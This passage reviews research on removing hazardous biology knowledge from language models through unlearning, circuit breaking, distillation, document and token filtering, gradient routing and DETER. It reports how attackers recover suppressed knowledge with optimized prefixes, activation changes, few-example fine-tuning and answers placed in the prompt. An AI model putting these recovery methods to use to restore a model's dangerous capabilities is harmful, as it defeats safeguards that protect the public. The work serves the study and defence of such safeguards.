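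However, Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of several attempts was right, while the original model had only one attempt. The altered model scored 27.8 per cent without optimized vectors when 100 replies were sampled per question. The vectors may therefore have contributed much less than the comparison of 2 with 17 suggests. But sampling adds no information about Harry Potter, so apart from lucky guesses, the correct answers it produced were also in the weights.

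### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such tests can give a model the knowledge they are supposed to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on questions about some of the invented authors in TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. The model then did significantly better on questions about the other authors, even though Phi-1.5 predates TOFU. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model guess. A held-out test therefore also needs a control model.

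Feng and colleagues' argument about optimized prompts is less convincing. Łucki and colleagues found a prefix of up to 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's WMDP-Bio score to 53.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers amount to about 1,430, so the prefix might contain them. But the search for the prefix used only six questions, whose answers take 12 bits, so it had no obvious source for the other answers.

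Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test answers and optimized a prefix on that copy, using seven questions. The same prefix raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They interpret the gain as injected knowledge. But it could mean the prefix helped the model use biology it already knew, since seven questions contain little information about the rest of the test.

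Their claim about answer formats is better supported. With the prefix from Łucki and colleagues' method, the RMU model scored 53.9 per cent when it had to choose a letter but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer. Hu and colleagues similarly recovered an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences. These results suggest that a recovered test score can overstate how useful the model has become to an attacker. They don't show that RMU removed the facts, because choosing the right letter that often still requires information.

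Evaluations can also overstate how well unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that score near zero on standard measures but still express the unlearned knowledge in related wording. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, warns against testing only a model's most likely reply.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) scores methods partly by how much knowledge returns under several recovery tests. One test rounds the weights to a lower precision, which adds no knowledge. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.412 to 0.418, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4 and erases the change.

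### Claims of durable removal

Newer methods resist relearning better, at least in their developers' own tests. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that accuracy on unlearned questions stayed below 40 per cent after five passes of retraining on similar data. Accuracy rose to about 50 per cent with most other methods, and random guessing gave about 35 per cent.

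*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that the earlier failures occurred because most methods separate target text from retained text mainly along the dominant directions in a model's activations, where relearning easily reverses the changes. Its method also uses minor directions, where the changes mostly survived relearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to existing unlearning methods that reduced recovery in every case tested, even when fine-tuning could change all the weights.

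*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama 3, fine-tuning on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and testing on 255 others. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. An attacker can also try many settings, so resistance at only a few is weak evidence that a method works. However, some of the recovery may have come from overlap between questions, which Deeb and Roger took care to remove in their own experiments.

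*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that no method it tested, including its own, withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning with eight examples per step. A company that keeps control of its model could reapply the unlearning with little compute after each round of fine-tuning, but nobody can enforce this once the weights are public. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on a tenth of the unlearned examples raised accuracy on the rest from zero to more than 60 per cent in the worst case.

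The claims of durable removal may be correct, but they need independent testing. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method is more resistant than three common ones but falls short of retraining without the data.

### Distilling into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that two models can behave almost identically and still relearn at very different speeds. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the target for unlearning. They also trained a filtered model of the same design on the English alone.

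Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the filtered model's on both languages. Judged by its outputs, the model had unlearned Korean nearly perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the filtered one. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the filtered model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the aim was to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

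Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives token i a probability p_i and the student gives it q_i, the loss is the sum of p_i·log(p_i/q_i) over all tokens, which is zero only when the two agree. The student learns from the teacher's outputs and never receives its weights, so knowledge that is in the weights but doesn't show in the outputs can't reach the student.

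A developer who needs unlearning has no filtered model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers. Students that started from random weights relearned the target domain much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. How slowly they relearned depended on how well the teacher had suppressed that domain. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU had 62 per cent accuracy on retained problems and 6.8 per cent on target problems. A teacher unlearned by making its target-domain predictions as uncertain as possible had 80 and 1.3 per cent, and its students were more resistant to relearning.

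Distilling into a completely new model costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the unlearned model and using it as the student. Each of its weights θ becomes

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, the student keeps 40 per cent of each old weight and adds a little noise. Distillation then repairs its performance on the retained domain. A larger α erases more of the old model, so it gives more resistance to relearning but takes more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

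The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using α = 0.25 and text equal to 0.015 per cent of its original training data. The treated model relearned WMDP material more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short distillation. The low α may also have contributed, since the student kept three quarters of every old weight.

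### What carries over to filtered models

The fast recoveries depended on knowledge the models had already learned in pretraining, so they are not evidence that ten harmless examples would teach hazardous biology to a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues' filtered models, which had the same design as the others but lacked the suppressed knowledge, learned it slowly.

However, those models are an idealized case. The filter was perfect because Korean is easy to separate from English, and the models were tiny. Real filters miss some of the data they are meant to remove, and a large model could learn new biology much faster than a small English-only model learns Korean.

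Deeb and Roger's test could help find what a filter missed. A developer would fine-tune the filtered model on some facts from the target domain, then test it on other, independent facts from that domain. Fine-tuning the filtered model on unrelated questions in the same format instead would show how much of any improvement came from learning the format. A large improvement beyond that would suggest that the filter let facts through or that the model could infer them. A small one would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was absent, since the test can miss facts. The test would not show how hard it would be to teach the model the target domain from scratch.

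## Testing language models trained without hazardous biology text

Language models that never trained on hazardous biology text resisted attempts to bring out that knowledge much better than models that had learned it and then had it suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues showed this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models that differed only in their data. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't change the scores of the models trained without hazardous text, which is good evidence that they had little hidden knowledge to recover. These models could still use hazardous facts given in a prompt. Flaws in the multiple-choice test also make some of the other results hard to interpret.

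### Choosing what to remove

The target domain was the biology covered by WMDP-Bio. The project that created this test also released 24,453 scientific papers on this domain, including the ones the test questions came from, and 66,360 papers on general biology.

O'Brien and colleagues made a blocklist of technical terms from the target-domain papers. They used Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to extract terms from 15,231 of the papers and check that each term was relevant to biological risk. After they dropped terms too common in general biology, 6,178 remained. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of them.

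In a trial on labelled documents, the blocklist flagged 98 per cent of those in the target domain. It also flagged many harmless ones. When the trial included ordinary web pages, only 44 per cent of the flagged documents belonged to the target domain. Some terms on the list, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", appear in many kinds of research.

To reduce these errors, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, to review flagged documents, using 198,184 labelled examples. They set it to remove a document if any part had more than about a 1 per cent estimated probability of belonging to the target domain.

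Training had a long main stage and a short final stage, called annealing, which used a richer mix of text. The researchers combined the two stages in several ways.

| Filter | How it worked | Main-stage documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist alone in the main stage, blocklist and classifier in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
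| Extra weak | Blocklist and classifier throughout, with a 50 per cent threshold | 0.94% | 2.02% |

Even with the classifier, the weak filter removed a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. They did not measure the filters' error rates on the actual training data, so it is unknown how much target-domain text got through. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

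The blocklist, the test questions and the main fine-tuning data all drew on the same collection of papers, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test. A developer filtering for another hazard without an expert-made collection might not do as well.

### Training the models

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used for annealing, were half web pages and half other text, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia and material written as questions or instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once to reach the same total. All other settings were identical, so differences in score should reflect the filtering, apart from chance variation between training runs.

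For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. They trained LoRA adapters to make the model's activations for target-domain text perpendicular to the original ones, while keeping its activations for other text close to the originals. In a second version, they added latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the model's activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model to suppress them anyway.

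### How far guessing goes on WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, so blind guessing should score 25 per cent. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger language models the answer options without the questions, the models chose correctly 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score far above chance on this test while knowing very little of the biology.

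They made two repaired versions. The first, a "robust" multiple-choice test, kept 868 questions after they removed the 405 that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question. The removed questions had inflated the models' scores. The unfiltered model scored 73.3 per cent on them and 43.2 per cent on the rest, while the strongly filtered model scored 49.1 and 34.7 per cent.

However, this removed only the questions that were easiest to guess. Llama 3.3, the best of the three models at guessing, had answered about 696 questions correctly from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 correct answers out of the remaining 868, or 33.5 per cent. The same calculation gives 28.7 and 26.8 per cent for the other two models. A model may therefore still be able to score about 34 per cent on the robust test without any knowledge of biology.

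The second version is a completion test of 1,076 questions. The model receives a question without any options, and the tester calculates how probable the model considers each of the four answers as a continuation. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies in another number below one. The test corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length:

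score = (1/L)·log Pr(answer | question).

For example, suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and another has four tokens with probabilities of 0.3 each. The short answer is more probable overall, at 0.02 against 0.0081. But the long answer has a higher geometric mean probability per token, at 0.3 against 0.14, so the test counts it as the model's choice.

Chance accuracy is still 25 per cent, but the options never appear together, so the model cannot compare them. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

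### Scores before any attack

The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model, lists scores for nearly the whole set. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Robust multiple-choice | Completion | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Extra weak filter | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
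| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.49 | 29.09 | 43.61 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.42 | 24.44 | 42.73 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 25.46 | 26.77 | 41.45 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 29.95 | 23.88 | 43.52 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.00 | 26.12 | 39.45 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.76 | 23.98 | 42.08 |

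On the completion test, the weak and strong filters each lowered the score to about chance. Random guessing on 1,076 questions would typically score within 1.3 percentage points of 25 per cent, and both filtered models were close to that range.

The filtered models scored 34 to 35 per cent on the robust multiple-choice test, which is too far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing to be luck. They may have some knowledge of the target domain, or they may have used general biology to rule out wrong answers. They may also have used shortcuts that remained in the test, since Llama 3.3 scored about the same without seeing the questions. Circuit breaking produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, possibly because it scrambles the model's processing of the options as well as the question, which would make shortcuts harder to use.

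The extra weak filter removed less than 1 per cent of the main-stage documents but achieved more than half of the strong filter's effect on the completion score. A more precise classifier might therefore achieve the full effect while discarding far less text.

The unfiltered model didn't know much of this biology either. It scored 36.3 per cent on the completion test, about what it would score if it knew 15 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest at random. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training once the model passed 50 per cent on the original test. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size from other developers, scored 58.3 per cent on the robust multiple-choice test and 42.9 per cent on the completion test. The experiments therefore show what happens when filtering removes a fairly small amount of knowledge from a model of modest ability.

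Filtering had little effect on general ability. The weak filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged, and the strong filter reduced it by 1.7 points. The weakly filtered model averaged higher than the unfiltered one across four general tests, but nearly all of the difference came from one test, LAMBADA. LAMBADA scores also rose by about ten points when the researchers gave the unfiltered model unrelated extra training. The researchers' claim of no net loss covers abilities outside biology.

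### Optimized inputs

O'Brien and colleagues first tried to recover the missing knowledge through the prompt. In one attack, they put 16 solved questions before each new one. In another, they searched for a sequence of real tokens that made the model answer 32 other questions correctly, then used that sequence for every test question. They report their attack results as graphs rather than exact scores.

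With the solved questions, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than the circuit-broken ones. With the optimized tokens, the filtered models were more resistant on average than the circuit-broken ones. The filtered models were particularly resistant on the completion test.

Neither method could have supplied much biology, because the answers to 32 four-option questions contain at most 64 bits of information, and the answers to 16 contain at most 32. If the filtered models had improved greatly on the completion test, the knowledge would almost certainly have been in their weights. They didn't, but this is weaker evidence that the knowledge was absent, because searches over real tokens often miss prompts that work.

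### Biology or test-taking?

In the next attack, the researchers optimized small changes to the model's activations at several depths, from the first layer to near the last, again using 32 questions that were not in the test. The changes were "surprisingly effective" at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but did not work on the completion test. The filtered models resisted every other attack on the weights or activations better than all the other models did.

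O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions from the attack. This is plausible because 64 bits are far too few to encode the biology behind hundreds of questions but enough to encode a habit such as favouring long answers. Such habits are much harder to use when the model cannot compare the options.

A model with partial knowledge that it can use only when it sees the options could also produce this pattern. The unlearned model that Łucki and colleagues attacked with an optimized prefix showed a similar split, despite strong evidence that it still had the knowledge. A difference between the two formats therefore doesn't establish that the filtered models had learned only tricks.

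The strongly filtered model and the unfiltered model with circuit breaking and LAT both started at 24.44 per cent on the completion test. After the attack on their activations, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model with circuit breaking and LAT. The attack could apparently recover some answers from a model that had learned them, so its failure on the filtered models suggests that they had few to recover.

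Multiple-choice results also seem to partly reflect test-taking skill. According to EleutherAI, annealing raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 38.3 to 43.0 per cent, but its completion score only from 36.1 to 36.3 per cent. The model seems to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions while learning little more of the biology they cover.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models scored badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. They further trained two finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents on other subjects, after screening the documents with the blocklist.

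| Model | Robust multiple-choice before | After practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | 2.07 points |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% | 1.96 points |

The difference between the models stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause it. The models were probably already familiar with the format, since their annealing data included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a large collection of tasks written as instructions.

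General practice added only about two points, so if better test-taking explains a much larger gain from altered activations, the model would probably have to be using tricks specific to WMDP-Bio. Repeating the attack and then showing the model only the answer options would test this directly. If its score rose just as much without the questions, the model would have learned to exploit the options rather than recall biology.

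### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

In the main fine-tuning attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the 24,453 target-domain papers in two passes, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors.

This experiment measures how quickly a filtered model learns the subject when trained on it directly. The test questions came from the same papers used in the attack, so the attack was bound to supply relevant information, and an improvement would not show that the filter had failed.

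All the models improved with fine-tuning. The circuit-broken models returned to about the level of the unfiltered model after a small amount of it, while the filtered models were still noticeably below that level after 305 million tokens on the relevant subject. By contrast, ten examples from other subjects had been enough to restore most of the score of a model unlearned with RMU.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards, which other researchers had undone within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack used more than three times as many steps as the attacks in any of the ten earlier studies in their comparison.

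The standard for success was modest, however. O'Brien and colleagues call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered baseline after the attack, so a model that had regained most of the missing knowledge could qualify. They explicitly do not claim that filtering would withstand an unlimited amount of good training data. The 305 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the models, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps could easily run more. The researchers think the cost of assembling the data is likely to be a bigger obstacle.

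Some descriptions of the result have been less careful. The filtered models acquired some of the missing knowledge from further training, but Casper said in a University of Oxford press release that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites the study and a later one as showing that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computing to undo than safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the difference is more than one order of magnitude. They did not calculate how much fine-tuning would close the gap completely. Later work with medical text, including *DETER* (2026), measures this directly.

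### Fine-tuning on the removed documents

An attacker might not have the expert-selected papers, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried documents that the filter had removed. They chose the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had rated most likely to belong to the target domain. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 150 million tokens of this text and compared the results with fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the expert-selected papers.

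The papers raised scores more, especially on the completion test. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that their main attack was demanding. It was more effective per token, which is unsurprising because the test's questions came from those papers. An attacker with a different goal would have no reason to expect the training text to match the knowledge they needed so closely.

The comparison also covers only 80,000 of the millions of documents that the filter removed, though most of the removed documents were probably of little relevance. O'Brien and colleagues expect that someone with all of the removed text could do better than the comparison suggests.

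### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is a clearer test of what was in the weights because it used the same procedure as the main attack but with text that did not concentrate on hazardous biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their ability to answer WMDP-Bio questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The filtered models are a control for the circuit-broken ones. If the Wikipedia articles had contained the answers, the filtered models should have learned some of them too. Since they did not, the circuit-broken models must have recovered knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed but not removed from their weights, as we would expect from the unlearning studies.

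The same comparison supports the claim that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. The fine-tuning exposed suppressed knowledge in a model of the same size and design, but none in the filtered models. Unlike the attacks on activations, the fine-tuning gave the same result on both tests.

The WikiText result does not exclude every kind of hidden knowledge. Circuit breaking is an added change that further training can disturb, while a filtered model might be bad at using a few facts that slipped past the filter. A better way to find those facts would be to fine-tune the model on some facts from the target domain and test it on independent ones, as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned models. The WikiText result still matters in practice because people often fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, which could accidentally remove circuit breaking.

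### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that teaching a filtered model false information about the target domain would make it even harder to attack. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target-domain papers in two ways and added the results to the annealing data. One version was meant to look plausible to a non-expert. The other mixed in so much school-level cell biology that it became nonsense. A sample describes the bacterium that causes anthrax as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

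The false documents gave no clear advantage over filtering alone. They made the models slightly slower to improve on the multiple-choice test during fine-tuning, but in several tests they raised the models' scores.

Surprisingly, the false biology documents helped the models answer real questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the tests, which would fit their explanation of the activation attack. However, Claude had instructions to leave common knowledge intact in the plausible version, so those documents probably also contained some true and useful biology.

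The false documents may also have failed because they were inconsistent. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so one document could contradict another, and the models had no coherent set of false beliefs to learn. Anthropic had earlier reported success with a related method, so better-designed documents might work.

### Answering with the passage in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous facts that appeared in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the target-domain papers and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each one. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract but hard for one who had not.

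The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version but did almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version, which included the abstract in the prompt. The unfiltered model may have done slightly better because it could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

The abstract supplied the answers, because the same models could not answer without it. The models had learned to read scientific English from the retained domain, which filtering is meant to leave intact.

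This is close to the easiest possible test of reading, because the model always received one short passage containing the answer. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could find the right documents, notice errors in them or combine many of them into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can search for the information can read it themselves, so a model that only repeats it adds little.

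A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could even benefit from this behaviour by giving only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology. Nobody can enforce such a restriction on a model that users have downloaded.

### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models could no longer answer the open-book questions reliably. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of target-domain text, so it can interfere with reading a passage as well as recalling a fact. The combination also resisted solved examples and altered activations better than filtering alone, but it resisted fine-tuning at most slightly better.

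Adding circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model reduced its MMLU score from 43.2 to 39.5 per cent and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 55.9 to 48.0 per cent. The weakly filtered model with circuit breaking and LAT, by contrast, had no loss on average across the four general tests.

No model withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test. Fine-tuning probably removed the circuit breaking, and the passage then supplied the missing facts. Filtering can make it harder to put knowledge back into the weights, but that matters less when the attacker can put the knowledge in the prompt. If this explanation is right, an attacker might not need hazardous text for the fine-tuning, because Wikipedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking in the unfiltered model. The researchers did not report results for fine-tuning on Wikipedia followed by the open-book test.

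### Limits of the experiments

The models were small and handled only text. Their annealing data included some instruction-style text, but the models were not separately fine-tuned to follow instructions reliably. O'Brien and colleagues recommend repeating the work with larger and more capable models. A stronger model might infer more from the biology left in its training data, or learn faster from papers an attacker supplies.

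The attacks set only a lower limit on what someone could recover. The researchers tuned them to be as strong as possible but expect other attacks to be more effective. For example, they did not train soft prompts on the filtered models, although their attack on activations was similar.

O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, as their target, so they didn't have to decide what counts as hazardous. A developer would have to make that decision, which is hard for subjects with both medical and military uses. WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, while making a weapon would also require planning and laboratory skill. The results may not extend to those skills or, as O'Brien and colleagues argue, to dispositions such as toxicity. Removing more than 8 per cent of the training documents could also have changed the models in ways that standard tests don't detect.

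## How much fine-tuning closes the gap left by filtering

In one study, filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, but in another they still lagged after 305 million. The smaller figure comes from a test of how well models predict medical articles, and much of their improvement probably came from learning the articles' style rather than medical knowledge. When learning the style helps less, catching up seems to take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens. That much fine-tuning still costs only tens or hundreds of dollars in computing time for anyone who has the right data.

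### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The biology study removed whole documents, whereas Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, because documents often mix material to remove with material to keep. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Models can also learn from short fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

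Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Biology was the closest subject left in the training data. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and compared two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Given the sentence "The nurse checked the catheter before lunch", the model would use "catheter" as context for predicting "before", but it would not be trained to predict "catheter" itself. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about medical words from seeing them in its input.

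To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder on an existing Google model and found about 600 features that responded to medical content. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computing. In tests on models with 521 million weights, for the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering.

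### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. This is the training compute a filtered model needs to reach a given loss on medical text, divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes if training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, because computation then grows with the square of model size. On that assumption, the 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights, and the document-filtered one about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on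 extending the unfiltered models' trend below the measured range.

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. In models with up to 521 million weights, starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### What the filtered models could answer

The largest models trained with either document or token filtering scored close to chance on medical questions from Indian entrance exams and the US licensing exam, even though the two methods had very different slowdowns. Token filtering reduced scores more than document filtering on the US questions and the medical part of MMLU. It also slightly reduced biology scores but had no visible effect on other subjects.

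Differences were clearer when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions and Claude Sonnet 4 judged those answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer than in the unfiltered model, and document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium that causes it. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but listed the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

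### When the labels are wrong

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and a fraction r of its decisions are flipped, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

If a classifier is 89 per cent accurate, flipping 5 per cent of its decisions raises its error rate from 11 to about 15 per cent. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors had less effect once the classifier was already poor.

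A developer can compensate for a weak classifier by removing anything that looks even slightly medical. This discards a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the retained domain from what is left. Rathi and Radford tested this by removing up to half of all tokens. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters gave a better balance between losing medical capability and keeping other capabilities, though at any given size they reduced performance in every domain.

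Token classifiers also worked better than document classifiers when the training labels were poor. When Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one, the strong token classifier was more accurate than the weak one, while the strong document classifier was less accurate. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for each token.

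### Gradient routing

Gradient routing deals with labelling errors differently. It lets the model learn the target domain, but steers that learning into a small set of weights that the developer later deletes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version that treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as target-domain updates only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
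- All other text trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In the main experiment, these weights belonged to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer.

The method can remove knowledge learned from target text that the classifier missed. Once the reserved weights handle most of the target domain, unlabelled target text also mainly updates those weights. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Ordinary filtering would have let the model learn from all of them. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

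The researchers also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared gradient routing with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Gradient routing made biology text the hardest for the model to predict, but reduced general knowledge by an amount equivalent to losing about 5 per cent of the training computation.

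The filtered models were then fine-tuned on an equal mix of biology and other articles until they predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Protection | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

Gradient routing did not beat strict filtering here, but it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. It also roughly matched the weak filter when Shilov and colleagues stopped the filtered model's training early to equalize general knowledge, so its resistance to fine-tuning was not just a sign of a weaker model.

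*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing while fine-tuning models with up to 32 billion weights, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work. It targets unwanted behaviour learned during that fine-tuning, so it does not show how well gradient routing keeps a subject out of a model of that size during pretraining.

### Teaching the medical models medicine

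Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their filtered models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until the models predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate that achieved this fastest. For models with 1.8 billion weights, overcoming document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as overcoming RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's processing of target text. Loss masking took three times as many tokens as RMU, and token removal took 13 times as many.

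In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi asked whether developers could use the documents they filter out. They first removed the most medical-looking 20 per cent of the corpus. While pretraining on the rest, they added one step of gradient ascent after every 50 training steps, using the most clearly medical quarter of the removed documents. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text less predictable. The extra steps added about 2 per cent to the computation.

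The table shows how much PubMed text the largest models, with 1.03 billion weights, needed to match the unfiltered model. Pretraining used about 20.6 billion tokens. The approximate number of fine-tuning steps is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by 40,960, the number used in each step.

| Protection | PubMed tokens | Share of pretraining | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2–3 |
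| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | 4 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.0011% | 6 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 51 |

DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning text to overcome as document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. It damaged the models' knowledge of biology more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

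RMU looks slightly better than document filtering here because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already trained on filtered data. Its small advantage doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering outlasts RMU.

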